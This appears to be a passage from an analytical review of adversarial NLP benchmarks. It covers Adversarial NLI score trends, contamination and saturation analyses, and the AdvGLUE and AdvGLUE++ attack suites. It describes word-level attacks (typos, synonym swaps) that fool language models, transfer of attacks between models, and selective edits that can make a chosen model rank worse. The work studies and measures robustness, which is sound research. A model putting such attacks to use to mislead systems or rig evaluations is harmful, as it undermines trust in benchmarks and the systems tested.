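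Averages over the three rounds are not comparable with R3 scores either, because R1 is much easier. In the original results, RoBERTa averaged 55.7% over the three rounds but scored 44.4% on R3. If the reasoning model also had a gap of about eleven points, its R3 score would be about 67%. The gap may well be smaller for a stronger model, but the table can't show that the reasoning model beat Llama 3.1 405B on R3.

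### Slow progress among fine-tuned models

The R3 scores of RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT are the easiest to compare, since all three were tested on the same set after training on all three rounds. XLNet's 48.3% in 2019 was the best of the original results, and ALBERT had reached 53.4% by January 2021. That month, DeBERTa passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE, a test of about the same age, so SuperGLUE had no room left for improvement while R3 still had plenty.

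This gives limited support to the original claim that human opponents would make a longer-lasting test. SuperGLUE's human estimate was a modest target, and the R3 writers had selected errors made by RoBERTa, a close relative of several of the models later tested on it. That selection could explain some of the test's durability, but results for large language models show that the test remained difficult for models beyond RoBERTa's close relatives.

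### Language models given a few examples

Large language models let researchers test NLI by describing the task in a prompt and adding a few solved examples, without changing the model's parameters. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, was an early model tested this way. OpenAI reported low scores for it on Adversarial NLI and, according to Madaan and colleagues, concluded that NLI was difficult for general-purpose models. Other researchers later reported low scores for Meta's first Llama models as well.

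In late 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested three Llama 3.1 models (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and three models from the French company Mistral. All six were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained the pair and a lettered list of labels. The team calculated the loss for each letter, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and took the letter with the lowest loss, and so the highest probability, as the answer.

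Without examples, the models did poorly on Adversarial NLI and on three of the other four NLI tests in the study. One solved example improved their scores considerably, three or four gave most of the improvement, and the scores levelled off after about ten. A single example can hardly teach a model to draw inferences, so much of the zero-shot failure probably came from unfamiliarity with the format or the meaning of the labels. The same problem may partly explain GPT-3's low scores.

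Adversarial NLI was the hardest of the five tests. The larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT on R3, but none exceeded 70%. The best scores on some of the other tests reached 80% to 90%. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because a score of 70% on R3's 1,200 examples has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

The 70% limit applies to a demanding test format in which the models had to answer immediately with a letter. Madaan and colleagues also left instruction-tuned models, which are further trained on requests and good responses, for later work. An instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B that could write out its reasoning might have scored higher.

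### The results from 2026

Perez and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, mainly to study how to use limited space in a prompt. They sorted possible examples by length and compared a few long ones with many short ones, in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On R3, the three larger models scored between 60.0 and 61.5 with no examples, and their best scores with examples ranged from 63.9 to 66.8.

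Instruction tuning seems to have removed much of the zero-shot problem, since these models did reasonably well with the instruction alone. Adding examples raised the six models' scores by 2.4 to 6.8 points. These gains are probably overstated, because Perez and colleagues report the best of many combinations of length and number of examples, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck.

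The zero-shot figures may also be less precise than they look. All six are multiples of 0.5, which would be unlikely for macro-F1 but is what accuracy on 200 examples would give. If they are accuracies on 200 examples, each has a margin of error of nearly seven points. Rounding to the nearest half point would also explain the pattern, so it is only a reason for caution about small gains.

Results on adversarial question answering are similar. On the questions from *Beat the AI*, Gemma 3 27B had an F1 score of 55.6 with no examples and 68.5 with 48 short examples. These scores leave room for improvement, but F1 also penalises correct answers worded differently from the official ones. The smaller Gemma 3 scored 66.7 on ordinary questions from Natural Questions and 60.0 on the adversarial ones. The two tests used passages of very different lengths, so the seven-point difference is a poor measure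 of how much difficulty adversarial writing adds, but it suggests that a good part of the missing score has other causes.

The reasoning model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested has the highest score in the table, 77.9%, with a margin of error of about four points either way because it was tested on 400 examples. None of these studies gives a score on the full R3 test for a leading reasoning model of 2025 or 2026. Perez and colleagues used models that were well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so those models' scores in the sixties don't show how well the strongest systems could do. A current model might score in the nineties on R3, or the doubtful labels might keep its score well below that.

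### Why the scores rose

Model size is the best-supported explanation for the later models' gains. The three Llama 3.1 models were all trained on the same number of tokens, and their R3 scores rose with model size. Perez and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The larger model led by 13.5 to 16 points with no examples and by about 11 to 15 points when each model had its best set of examples.

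Madaan and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same two trillion tokens. They tested each model repeatedly during training, giving it four examples. The larger model began to improve on Adversarial NLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed the fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The smaller model improved much more slowly across the NLI tests, though the released Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained for longer, did better.

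Size alone can't explain this. Gemma 3 27B has about a fifteenth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B but came fairly close to its limit of 70%, even allowing for the different measures. The newer model also had instruction tuning and a different training mixture, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

The adversarial training pairs are public, so a developer could include them in instruction tuning. A user who then tests the model with three examples in the prompt would call the result few-shot, although the model had effectively been fine-tuned on the task. In the original results, adding R3's training data raised BERT's R3 score from 33.4% to 46.1%, even though the R3 writers had not worked against BERT. A large language model might gain less, since it starts from a higher score. To measure the gain, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models,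 one with these pairs and one without.

Reasoning before answering is a plausible cause of further gains because many of the examples require several steps. To check the two ages in the *Toolbox Murders* example, a model has to find two release dates and subtract each from the current year. A model that must answer with a single letter cannot write down the intermediate results. Better reasoning can also lower a model's score here, because the ages are out of date and a model that calculates them correctly will reject them.

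The reasoning model scored 22 points higher than the fine-tuned RoBERTa, but the two systems differ in almost every other way, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning. Running one model on the same examples with its reasoning switched on and off would be a much better test.

### Whether test items leaked into the training data

A model's training data could also have included test examples, since Adversarial NLI has been public since 2019 and language models train on huge collections of web text. If a model was trained on an example together with its label, a correct answer may come from memorization instead of inference.

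To look for such contamination, Madaan and colleagues searched the training data of their own two models for runs of eight consecutive tokens that also appear in a test example. An example's contamination score is the percentage of its tokens that belong to such a run. The team then chose a threshold, counted every example above it as contaminated and calculated the estimated performance gain:

gain = accuracy on all examples − accuracy on the clean examples

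If a model gets 66% of the whole test right but 60% of the clean part, the estimated gain from contamination is six percentage points. The team repeated the calculation at many thresholds because it is unclear how much overlap gives a model a real advantage.

They found almost no gain on any of the five tests and concluded that contamination does not explain the high scores. The evidence is weaker for Adversarial NLI. Almost every example shared at least one run of eight tokens with the training data, so the strictest threshold left very few clean ones. The estimated gain rose sharply at that threshold, but it also fluctuated as the team added examples to the clean set. Madaan and colleagues therefore attribute the rise to the small number of examples. This is reasonable, because if only 30 clean examples remained and a model got 60% of them right, the margin of error would be about 18 points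 either way, enough to hide a large gain or create a false one.

The overlap probably comes mostly from the passages, many of which are from Wikipedia. Reading a Wikipedia article in advance doesn't reveal whether a crowdworker's statement about it is true, false or neither. But the method barely distinguishes this harmless overlap from a real leak. Suppose a passage has 80 tokens and its hypothesis has 12. If the training data contain only the passage, the contamination score is 87%. If they also contain the hypothesis, it is 100%. Only a threshold between these scores would separate the two cases, and the score doesn't depend on whether the label appeared with the text.

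The comparison also assumes that clean and contaminated examples are equally difficult. They might not be in R3, since Wikipedia passages are probably easier to find on the web than passages from some of the other genres and need different kinds of inference. A leak could go unnoticed if the contaminated examples were harder to begin with.

The most important limit is that Madaan and colleagues analysed only the two models they had trained themselves, on a different data mixture from that of the released Llama and Mistral models. Their analysis therefore can't rule out contamination in Llama 3.1 405B, let alone in models released in 2025 and 2026.

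The scores are evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had memorised the labels should get nearly everything right. Partial leakage remains possible. Testing a model on new pairs, written in the same way about passages published after its training ended, would check for leakage more directly than another search for overlapping text.

### Saturated or out of use

In late 2024, Adversarial NLI still separated large models from small ones, and Madaan and colleagues concluded that it had the clearest room for improvement of their five tests. But they also describe NLI tests as rarely used for evaluating large language models. This suggests that researchers lost interest in the set before anyone showed that it had saturated.

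The remaining room for improvement depends on how many of the apparent errors were real. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's mistakes on MNLI and found every one at least partly open to interpretation. One passage says you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexation is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but the model predicted neutral, the label chosen by 31 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI. On the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, the model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7% when the team scored it against each pair's majority label in ChaosNLI instead of the original label.

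The team didn't repeat this exercise for Adversarial NLI. Some of the errors there must also be disputes about the label, but the experts who checked the development examples flagged too few to explain a 30% failure rate. The reasoning model's 77.9% is also below the rate at which verifiers agreed with the writers.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated only if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the test has merely stagnated, and a better kind of model might still score measurably higher than the rest.

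Their saturation index starts from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. They divide this gap by an estimate of its standard error and convert the result, R, into a number between zero and one:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The ordinary formula divides by n, the number of examples in the test, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n to keep the size of a test from dominating the result. R3 has 1,200 examples, so they divide by about 35.

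This choice can determine whether a test counts as saturated. Suppose the top five models on R3 scored between 64% and 70%. The standard error would be 11.3 points, R would be 0.53 and the index would be 0.75, which means high saturation. With the ordinary formula, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the index would be almost zero. A six-point gap on 1,200 examples is a real difference by the usual standards, and the best model would still get 30% of the test wrong. A high index therefore doesn't show that models have mastered a test. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe LiveBench, which has an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%, as a case of stagnation.

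Adversarial NLI is one of the 60 tests in their study, of which 29 had high or very high saturation. Its inclusion is some evidence that people still used it. The team began with evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept tests that appeared in at least five. But they later added tests to fill gaps in the sample, so inclusion doesn't prove that five developers reported a score. Adversarial NLI is probably better described as out of fashion than out of use.

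The study offers only weak support for the idea that adversarial collection keeps a test useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that adversarial or regularly renewed tests such as Dynabench resist saturation, but they didn't compare adversarial tests with the rest. Two of the renewed tests in their sample resisted saturation poorly, with saturation scores of 0.99 for LiveBench and 0.77 for LiveCodeBench. Crowdsourced tests were more saturated than expert-written ones, but they were also older. Saturation rose modestly with age, from 43% of tests under two years old to 55% of those over five, though this difference could be due to chance.

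Larger tests were less saturated, which Akhtar and colleagues take as a reason to build bigger ones. Part of this correlation follows from the formula for the saturation index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. The advice is still sound, since larger tests can detect smaller differences, but the correlation adds little evidence for it.

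Humanity's Last Exam (2025) is a useful comparison because it also screened questions against current models and kept the hard ones. It recruited subject experts instead of crowdworkers, and its questions require specialist knowledge more than careful reading of a short passage. In the 2026 saturation study, the scores of its top five models spanned 11.4 points on 2,500 questions, which gives a low saturation index of 0.22. The published standard error implies that the best model scored about 38% and the fifth about 26%, assuming that all five scored below half. The exam was therefore still separating leading models about a year after its release. As with R3, the very low scores of the models used for screening are a poor measure of their ability. The later spread between models is better evidence that the questions are useful, at least for models that were not used in the screening.

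A saturated test may still be informative if researchers look at how models reach their answers. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. They showed a language model pairs of correct solutions and had it judge which came from the more capable system. These judgements predicted newer models' performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one.

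That experiment's tests covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether the method would work for NLI. It couldn't work for a model that outputs only a label, because there would be no solution to read. It might work for a reasoning model, but judgements based on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

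## Adversarial GLUE, and whether passing old attacks means resisting new ones

Unlike Adversarial NLI, Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) consists mostly of existing test sentences slightly altered by programs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) created it as a common test of robustness because researchers who claimed to have made models more robust had each checked the claim differently.

Later models score much higher on AdvGLUE than models from 2021. But its attacks are old and were made against BERT and RoBERTa, so a model that handles them may still fail when someone attacks it directly.

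### Fourteen attacks on five tasks

AdvGLUE covers five of GLUE's nine tasks. Three are forms of NLI: MNLI, RTE (which has only two labels, entailment or not) and QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The others are SST-2, where the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing.

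The team attacked sentences from GLUE's development sets and added examples from earlier adversarial tests. They count 14 attacks in three groups, with StressTest and CheckList appearing twice because each supplied both distracting text and complete examples.

| Group | Attacks | Test examples | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CompAttack | 2,546 | Misspell words or replace them with similar ones |
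| Sentence-level | SCPN, T3, AdvFever, StressTest, CheckList | 1,685 | Rephrase a sentence or add irrelevant text, such as a web address |
| Human-written | Adversarial NLI, AdvSQuAD, StressTest, CheckList | 747 | Reuse examples that people wrote or generated from templates |

The label "human-written" fits the last group only loosely. Two thirds of it comes from templates, and AdvSQuAD is the set of distracting sentences that Jia and Liang produced partly with a program. Only the 193 examples from Adversarial NLI came from people trying to fool a model as it responded.

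Most of the word-level attacks find the words that most affect the reference model's answer, then try replacements until the answer changes. TextBugger uses typos, such as a missing letter or a zero in place of an "o". TextFooler picks synonyms, BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context, and SememePSO uses a database of word meanings. CompAttack combines these approaches.

One review says a film's primitive force "seems to bubble up from the vast collective memory of the combatants". The attack changed "bubble" to "bybble", and the models switched their prediction from positive to negative. A reader would barely notice the change and still see that the review is favourable.

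The reference models were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all fine-tuned on GLUE. The team screened the generated examples in three steps:

1. They attacked one reference model and kept an example only if it also fooled the other two.
2. They dropped word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the examples that an automatic measure rated most similar to the originals.
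3. They showed each remaining example to five crowdworkers and kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

Workers first had to label at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples correctly. Only 33 of the 100 who tried MNLI qualified. About 35% of the final test did not go through this screening, because the team already considered the distracting additions and the human-written examples valid.

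### What the screening removed

Wang, Xu and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their claim that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled people as well as models. The table follows 1,000 word-level attacks that fooled their target model, using average rejection rates over the five tasks.

| Reason for rejection | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three reference models | 546 | 454 |
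| Changed too many words | 259 | 195 |
| Fewer than four workers agreed on a label | 77 | 118 |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 46 | 72 |

The screening as a whole rejected about 93% of these examples, but more than half failed only because they didn't transfer, which doesn't show whether a person would still understand them. The workers rejected 123 of the 195 examples they saw, or 63%. This is the better estimate of how often an attack spoils an example that has passed the automatic checks.

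The rate depends heavily on the attack. By the same calculation, workers rejected about 37% of TextBugger's examples and 66–70% of those from each of the other four methods. This makes sense, since people can usually recognise a misspelt word, while a replacement word may mean something else.

Some bad examples got through. In one published example, the first question originally asked about learning mixed martial arts at 26 and the second at 24. The attack rewrote the first question and changed the age to 24. The two questions now mean nearly the same thing, but the official label is still "not equivalent", so a model that gives the sensible answer is marked wrong.

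As in Adversarial NLI, the human scores come from the same votes that decided which examples to keep. A randomly chosen worker's label matched the majority label between 85% and 92% of the time, depending on the task, but requiring at least four of five workers to agree already guaranteed an expected rate of at least 80%.

### First scores, and what robust training added

The table gives average scores over the five tasks for the large version of each model. The BERT and RoBERTa models are newly trained, but of the same kinds that the attacks targeted. The last three rows are RoBERTa models trained with methods meant to make them more robust.

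| Model | Ordinary GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 | 38.9 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.5 | 41.8 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.1 | 46.0 | 43.0 |

Every model lost at least 30 points, including those that no attack had targeted. The selection effect found in Adversarial NLI probably lowers the scores of BERT and RoBERTa further.

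Bowman and Dahl object that a model can score well on an adversarial test by making different errors from the reference model. Wang, Xu and colleagues reply that selecting examples that transfer between models solves this problem, noting that ELECTRA, which no attack had targeted, scored lower than RoBERTa. Their reply is only partly convincing, because this selection concentrates the test on errors that BERT and RoBERTa share, and T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa all scored higher than both.

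ELECTRA's result is also odd. It got 23% right on RTE, where guessing would give about 50%, and 15% to 20% on MNLI, where guessing would give 33%, yet it matched or beat RoBERTa on the other three tasks. Reversing all its RTE answers would raise its score to 77%, close to DeBERTa's 79%. ELECTRA may share RoBERTa's weaknesses on those two tasks, but a label-coding error would produce the same pattern.

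Robust training added little. SMART and FreeLB train a model to handle small changes to the numbers that represent words, while InfoBERT uses ideas from information theory to limit the influence of noise. SMART raised RoBERTa's average by 3.5 points, but the whole gain came from the 304 examples in RTE, where the score rose from 45% to 70%. The average over the other four tasks fell by about two points. FreeLB made almost no difference overall, and InfoBERT lowered the average by four points.

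The examples from Adversarial NLI were much harder than the automated attacks. DeBERTa scored between 63% and 75% on the different kinds of word-level attack but only 23% on the Adversarial NLI examples, and none of the ten systems in the study reached 30% on them. Some of the gap arises because guessing would score only 33% on these examples, compared with 50% on most of the other tasks, but that difference is too small to explain all of it.

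### Later models on the same attacks

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT on AdvGLUE without giving it any solved examples. AdvGLUE's test set is hidden, so they used the public development sets, which had 78 to 148 examples per task in their study. ChatGPT got 60% right on SST-2, 82% on QQP, 68% on MNLI, 66% on QNLI and 75% on RTE. The margin of error is about eight points either way on SST-2 and nine on QQP.

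These percentages are 100 minus the study's "attack success rates". An attack success rate should be the share of examples that a model gets right before the attack and wrong after it, but the published figures match plain error rates. The SST-2 figure, for example, matches 59 errors in 148 examples. The study also gives a rate of 55.3% for the full R3 test, which can't be a true attack success rate because R3's examples have no unaltered versions. ChatGPT's accuracy on R3 was therefore 44.7%, about the same as that of the RoBERTa model fine-tuned on all three rounds in 2019.

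The difference matters because a model can get an attacked example wrong for reasons unrelated to the attack. In one QNLI example, the question asks for the minimum requirement for teaching in Canada, and the sentence says that most provinces require a second bachelor's degree to become a qualified teacher. The attack only added a random user name. ChatGPT classified the sentence as answering the question, which is defensible but contradicts the official label. It might well have given the same answer without the user name.

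*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems by testing the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the larger hidden test and on the matching ordinary examples. The table shows their results with the simplest prompt, along with those of the best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard at the time.

| Model | Ordinary examples | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's best model | 92.7 | 65.8 | 26.9 |
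| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 9.4 |

GPT-4 was five points behind the leaderboard's best model on ordinary examples but twelve points ahead on AdvGLUE. Some of this large improvement on the attacks may be because GPT-4 is less similar to the reference models, BERT and RoBERTa, than most of the models tested in 2021 were.

Warning the models about typos and other tricks made little difference to GPT-4, which scored 78.4 with the warning. GPT-3.5's score fell to 64.1, and the share of its answers outside the permitted options rose from 2% to 10%. It often responded that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, sometimes correctly.

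GPT-4 improved most over DeBERTa on the human-written material. It got 63% of the Adversarial NLI examples right, 40 points more than DeBERTa, and averaged 80% on word-level attacks, 13 points more. GPT-3.5 got 39% of the Adversarial NLI examples right and averaged 73% on word-level attacks. The larger models seem to have gained more in drawing inferences than in handling altered words, though DeBERTa's lower score on inferences left more room for improvement.

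### New attacks made on newer models

Wang, Chen and colleagues then tested whether new attacks would be more effective. They built AdvGLUE++ by running word-level attacks against three open language models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. These models answer by generating text, so the attacks lowered the probability of generating the correct label instead of changing a classifier's output. The team then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the altered sentences.

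GPT-4's average accuracy was 78.2% on AdvGLUE, 55.6% on the attacks made against Alpaca, 59.0% on those against Vicuna and 63.3% on those against StableVicuna. The AdvGLUE average isn't directly comparable with the others, because AdvGLUE also contains sentence-level and human-written examples. The next table covers only word-level attacks. It gives accuracy averaged over tasks and attack methods, calculated from the error rates in *DecodingTrust*, which lists the same five methods for both sets.

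| Word-level attacks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE, against BERT and RoBERTa | 72.5 | 80.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, against Alpaca | 53.3 | 56.5 |
| AdvGLUE++, against Vicuna | 44.4 | 53.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, against StableVicuna | 60.2 | 64.5 |

Both models scored about 20 points lower on the new set, AdvGLUE++, even when the kind of attack was the same. The drop could mean that doing well on the old attacks gave little protection against new ones, but it could also reflect a difference in how carefully people checked the two sets. AdvGLUE's workers rejected 63% of the word-level examples that reached them, while the main account of AdvGLUE++ describes no screening by people.

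A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose AdvGLUE++ contains the same mixture that AdvGLUE's workers saw. About 40% of the examples are ambiguous, 23% have a new meaning that no longer fits the old label, and 37% are valid. GPT-4 gets 80% of the valid ones right, as it did on the old attacks, and matches the official label on half of the ambiguous ones. When the meaning has changed, it gives the newly correct answer 80% of the time and so matches the outdated label only 20% of the time. Its measured accuracy would be:

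0.40 × 50% + 0.23 × 20% + 0.37 × 80% ≈ 54%

GPT-4's actual average over the three new sets was 58%. Invalid examples could therefore account for the whole drop, even if the new attacks were no stronger than the old ones. The true share of invalid examples in AdvGLUE++ may be lower, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 resisted the attacks, but it makes the size of the drop poor evidence of how vulnerable GPT-4 was.

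The results for individual tasks add to the doubt. On QQP, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 92% on AdvGLUE to 23% on the attacks made against Alpaca, and GPT-3.5's fell from 82% to 25%. The two lower scores are far below chance for a task with two answers. Replacing a word in one of two matching questions can easily change its meaning, which makes "not equivalent" the right answer. On SST-2, by contrast, GPT-4 did better on all three new sets than on AdvGLUE, though AdvGLUE's figure includes the harder sentence-level attacks. GPT-4's average accuracy over SST-2, QNLI and the two MNLI sets fell only from 72% to 65%.

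But wrong labels can't explain all the failures. GPT-3.5 misclassified 64% of the sentiment examples that the SemAttack method produced against Alpaca, while GPT-4 misclassified only 39%. If the labels had been the only problem, GPT-4 should have done little or no better than GPT-3.5. At least some of the new attacks must therefore have exposed real weaknesses in GPT-3.5.

Two of the paper's other figures are also less dramatic than they look. It highlights a 100% success rate against GPT-3.5 for one attack on one MNLI set, but the percentages for other attacks on that set are consistent with samples of only 13 and 17 examples, so the 100% may also come from a small sample. The paper measures GPT-4's drops of 24 to 32 points on AdvGLUE++ from its accuracy on AdvGLUE's original sentences, but the attacks in AdvGLUE++ may have succeeded mainly on sentences that GPT-4 would have misclassified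 more often even unaltered.

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) included both AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ in an evaluation of more than 50 models. They report that GPT-4o was susceptible to adversarial attacks and that ChatGPT had trouble with examples from MNLI. Their version of AdvGLUE has 576 examples, the same number as the public development examples in the ChatGPT study, so newer models may have seen them in training. They also average the results on the two sets into a single robustness score, so AdvGLUE++ counts for half, and any invalid labels in it would make every model look less robust.

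A study in the 2026 findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics also used AdvGLUE++, but mainly on LLaMA-2, a model family from 2023. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) measured robustness as the drop in accuracy from ordinary examples to attacked ones. The 13-billion-parameter models generally lost more accuracy than the 7-billion ones, and the chat versions generally lost more than base versions.

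Asante and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily more robust. That may be right, but a drop in accuracy is a misleading measure when models start from different levels. A model that falls from 90% to 65% loses more than one that falls from 60% to 50%, but it still gets more of the attacked examples right. Their finding that compressing a model often made it more robust may have the same problem, since a compressed model may have less accuracy to lose. These results show that AdvGLUE++ remained in use, but they provide little evidence about how the strongest models of 2026 would handle such attacks.

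### Why stored attacks give only an upper bound

Wang, Hu and colleagues start from the usual definition of adversarial robustness, which uses the highest loss that any permitted change to each example can produce. The corresponding accuracy measure counts an example as correct only if the model answers correctly after every permitted change.

Let E(x) be the permitted edits of a sentence x, and let s(x) be the one edit stored in the test. If v is 1 when model g answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then:

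min over e in E(x) of v(e, g) ≤ v(s(x), g)

The left side is the result against the best possible opponent, and the right side is the result on the stored edit. The opponent can always use the stored edit, so the left side can never be higher. The same holds for averages over all the test sentences, so accuracy on stored attacks is an upper bound on accuracy against an opponent who works under the same rules.

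A model's accuracy on stored attacks can be much higher than its accuracy against new ones. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 stored attacks. An opponent then tries ten new edits on each of those 80 sentences, and each edit has an independent 5% chance of fooling the model. The chance that the model answers correctly after all ten edits to a sentence is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about 48 correct answers on average.

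The bound applies only to the sentences in the test. AdvGLUE's generated examples come from sentences on which attacks had already fooled three models. The rest of GLUE may be harder to attack, so a model's worst-case accuracy on GLUE as a whole could be higher than its AdvGLUE score. The bound also depends on correct labels, because a wrong label can lower the score on the stored examples without giving an attacker a legitimate way to fool the model.

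AdvGLUE++ doesn't remove this limit, because the attacks it uses on GPT-4 are also stored ones, developed against other models. An attacker who could query GPT-4 after each edit and keep trying should fool it at least as often with valid examples.

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They attacked 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects and measures knowledge more than language understanding. They used BAE, which replaces words using suggestions from BERT, to target each of three open models in turn, then ran all three on the altered questions. This separates the effect of attacks aimed at a model from the effect of attacks aimed at the other two. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

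| Model | Unaltered questions | Attacks on the other two models | Attacks on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74 | 68 and 69 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 60 and 64 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 51 and 53 | 47 |

Scores fell by 5 to 9 points under attacks aimed at another model, and by 12 to 22 points under attacks aimed at the model being tested. Qwen2-7B lost 6 points on edits made against Mistral but 22 when the same method targeted Qwen2-7B itself, so a researcher who tested it only on the Mistral edits would underestimate how much the method could lower its score. Invalid questions are a less likely explanation for the losses here than in AdvGLUE++. If the edits had mainly made the questions invalid, the other two models would have lost about as much as the target.

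Dubrovsky and colleagues say that the target rarely lost over 5 points more than the others without extra measures to make the attacks selective. Their figures show larger differences for every target, from 6 to 14 points with BAE. The target also lost more when they used typos instead of new words.

Qwen2-7B led on the unaltered questions, but it scored 52% after the attacks aimed at it, behind Llama at 60%. It stayed ahead of Mistral, at 51%, by only about three questions.

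The team could change rankings further by accepting an edit only if it fooled the target and left the other models' answers correct. In one test, Qwen2-7B initially led the smaller Qwen2-1.5B by 74% to 58%. After these selective attacks, the smaller model led by 62% to 58%. This shows that someone who controls the altered questions can make a chosen competitor look worse. It isn't evidence that the smaller model is more robust, because the rule for choosing edits made such a result likely.

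AdvGLUE's designers selected edits that made BERT and RoBERTa models fail. A ranking on AdvGLUE is therefore most informative for models unrelated to those two, though it still measures only how well they handle old attacks.

### Examples written by people

The argument about stored attacks applies to Adversarial NLI in a weaker form. A new writer given the same passage and target label can submit the old hypothesis or write a better one, so accuracy on the stored examples is still an upper bound on how often a model would withstand the best possible writer on those passages.

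The worst case is less useful here, however, because a writer doesn't have to stay close to an original sentence. With enough attempts, someone could probably find a valid hypothesis that fools any imperfect model on almost any passage, so worst-case accuracy would be near zero for good and bad models alike. Measuring how often writers succeed for a given amount of effort, as the verified error rate tries to do, is more informative, but it requires people to write against the model under test. RoBERTa did much better on R1 after training on it, but writers still found new errors in R2, so scores on old examples can't replace new attempts to fool the model.

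Most of the stored human-written examples still require a model to combine facts, work out a date or interpret an indirect phrase, which automated attacks mostly don't test. Tolerating typos doesn't help with these inferences. GPT-4's 40-point lead over DeBERTa on the Adversarial NLI examples is therefore good evidence of progress on them, but it doesn't show how often a person could fool GPT-4 with new examples.
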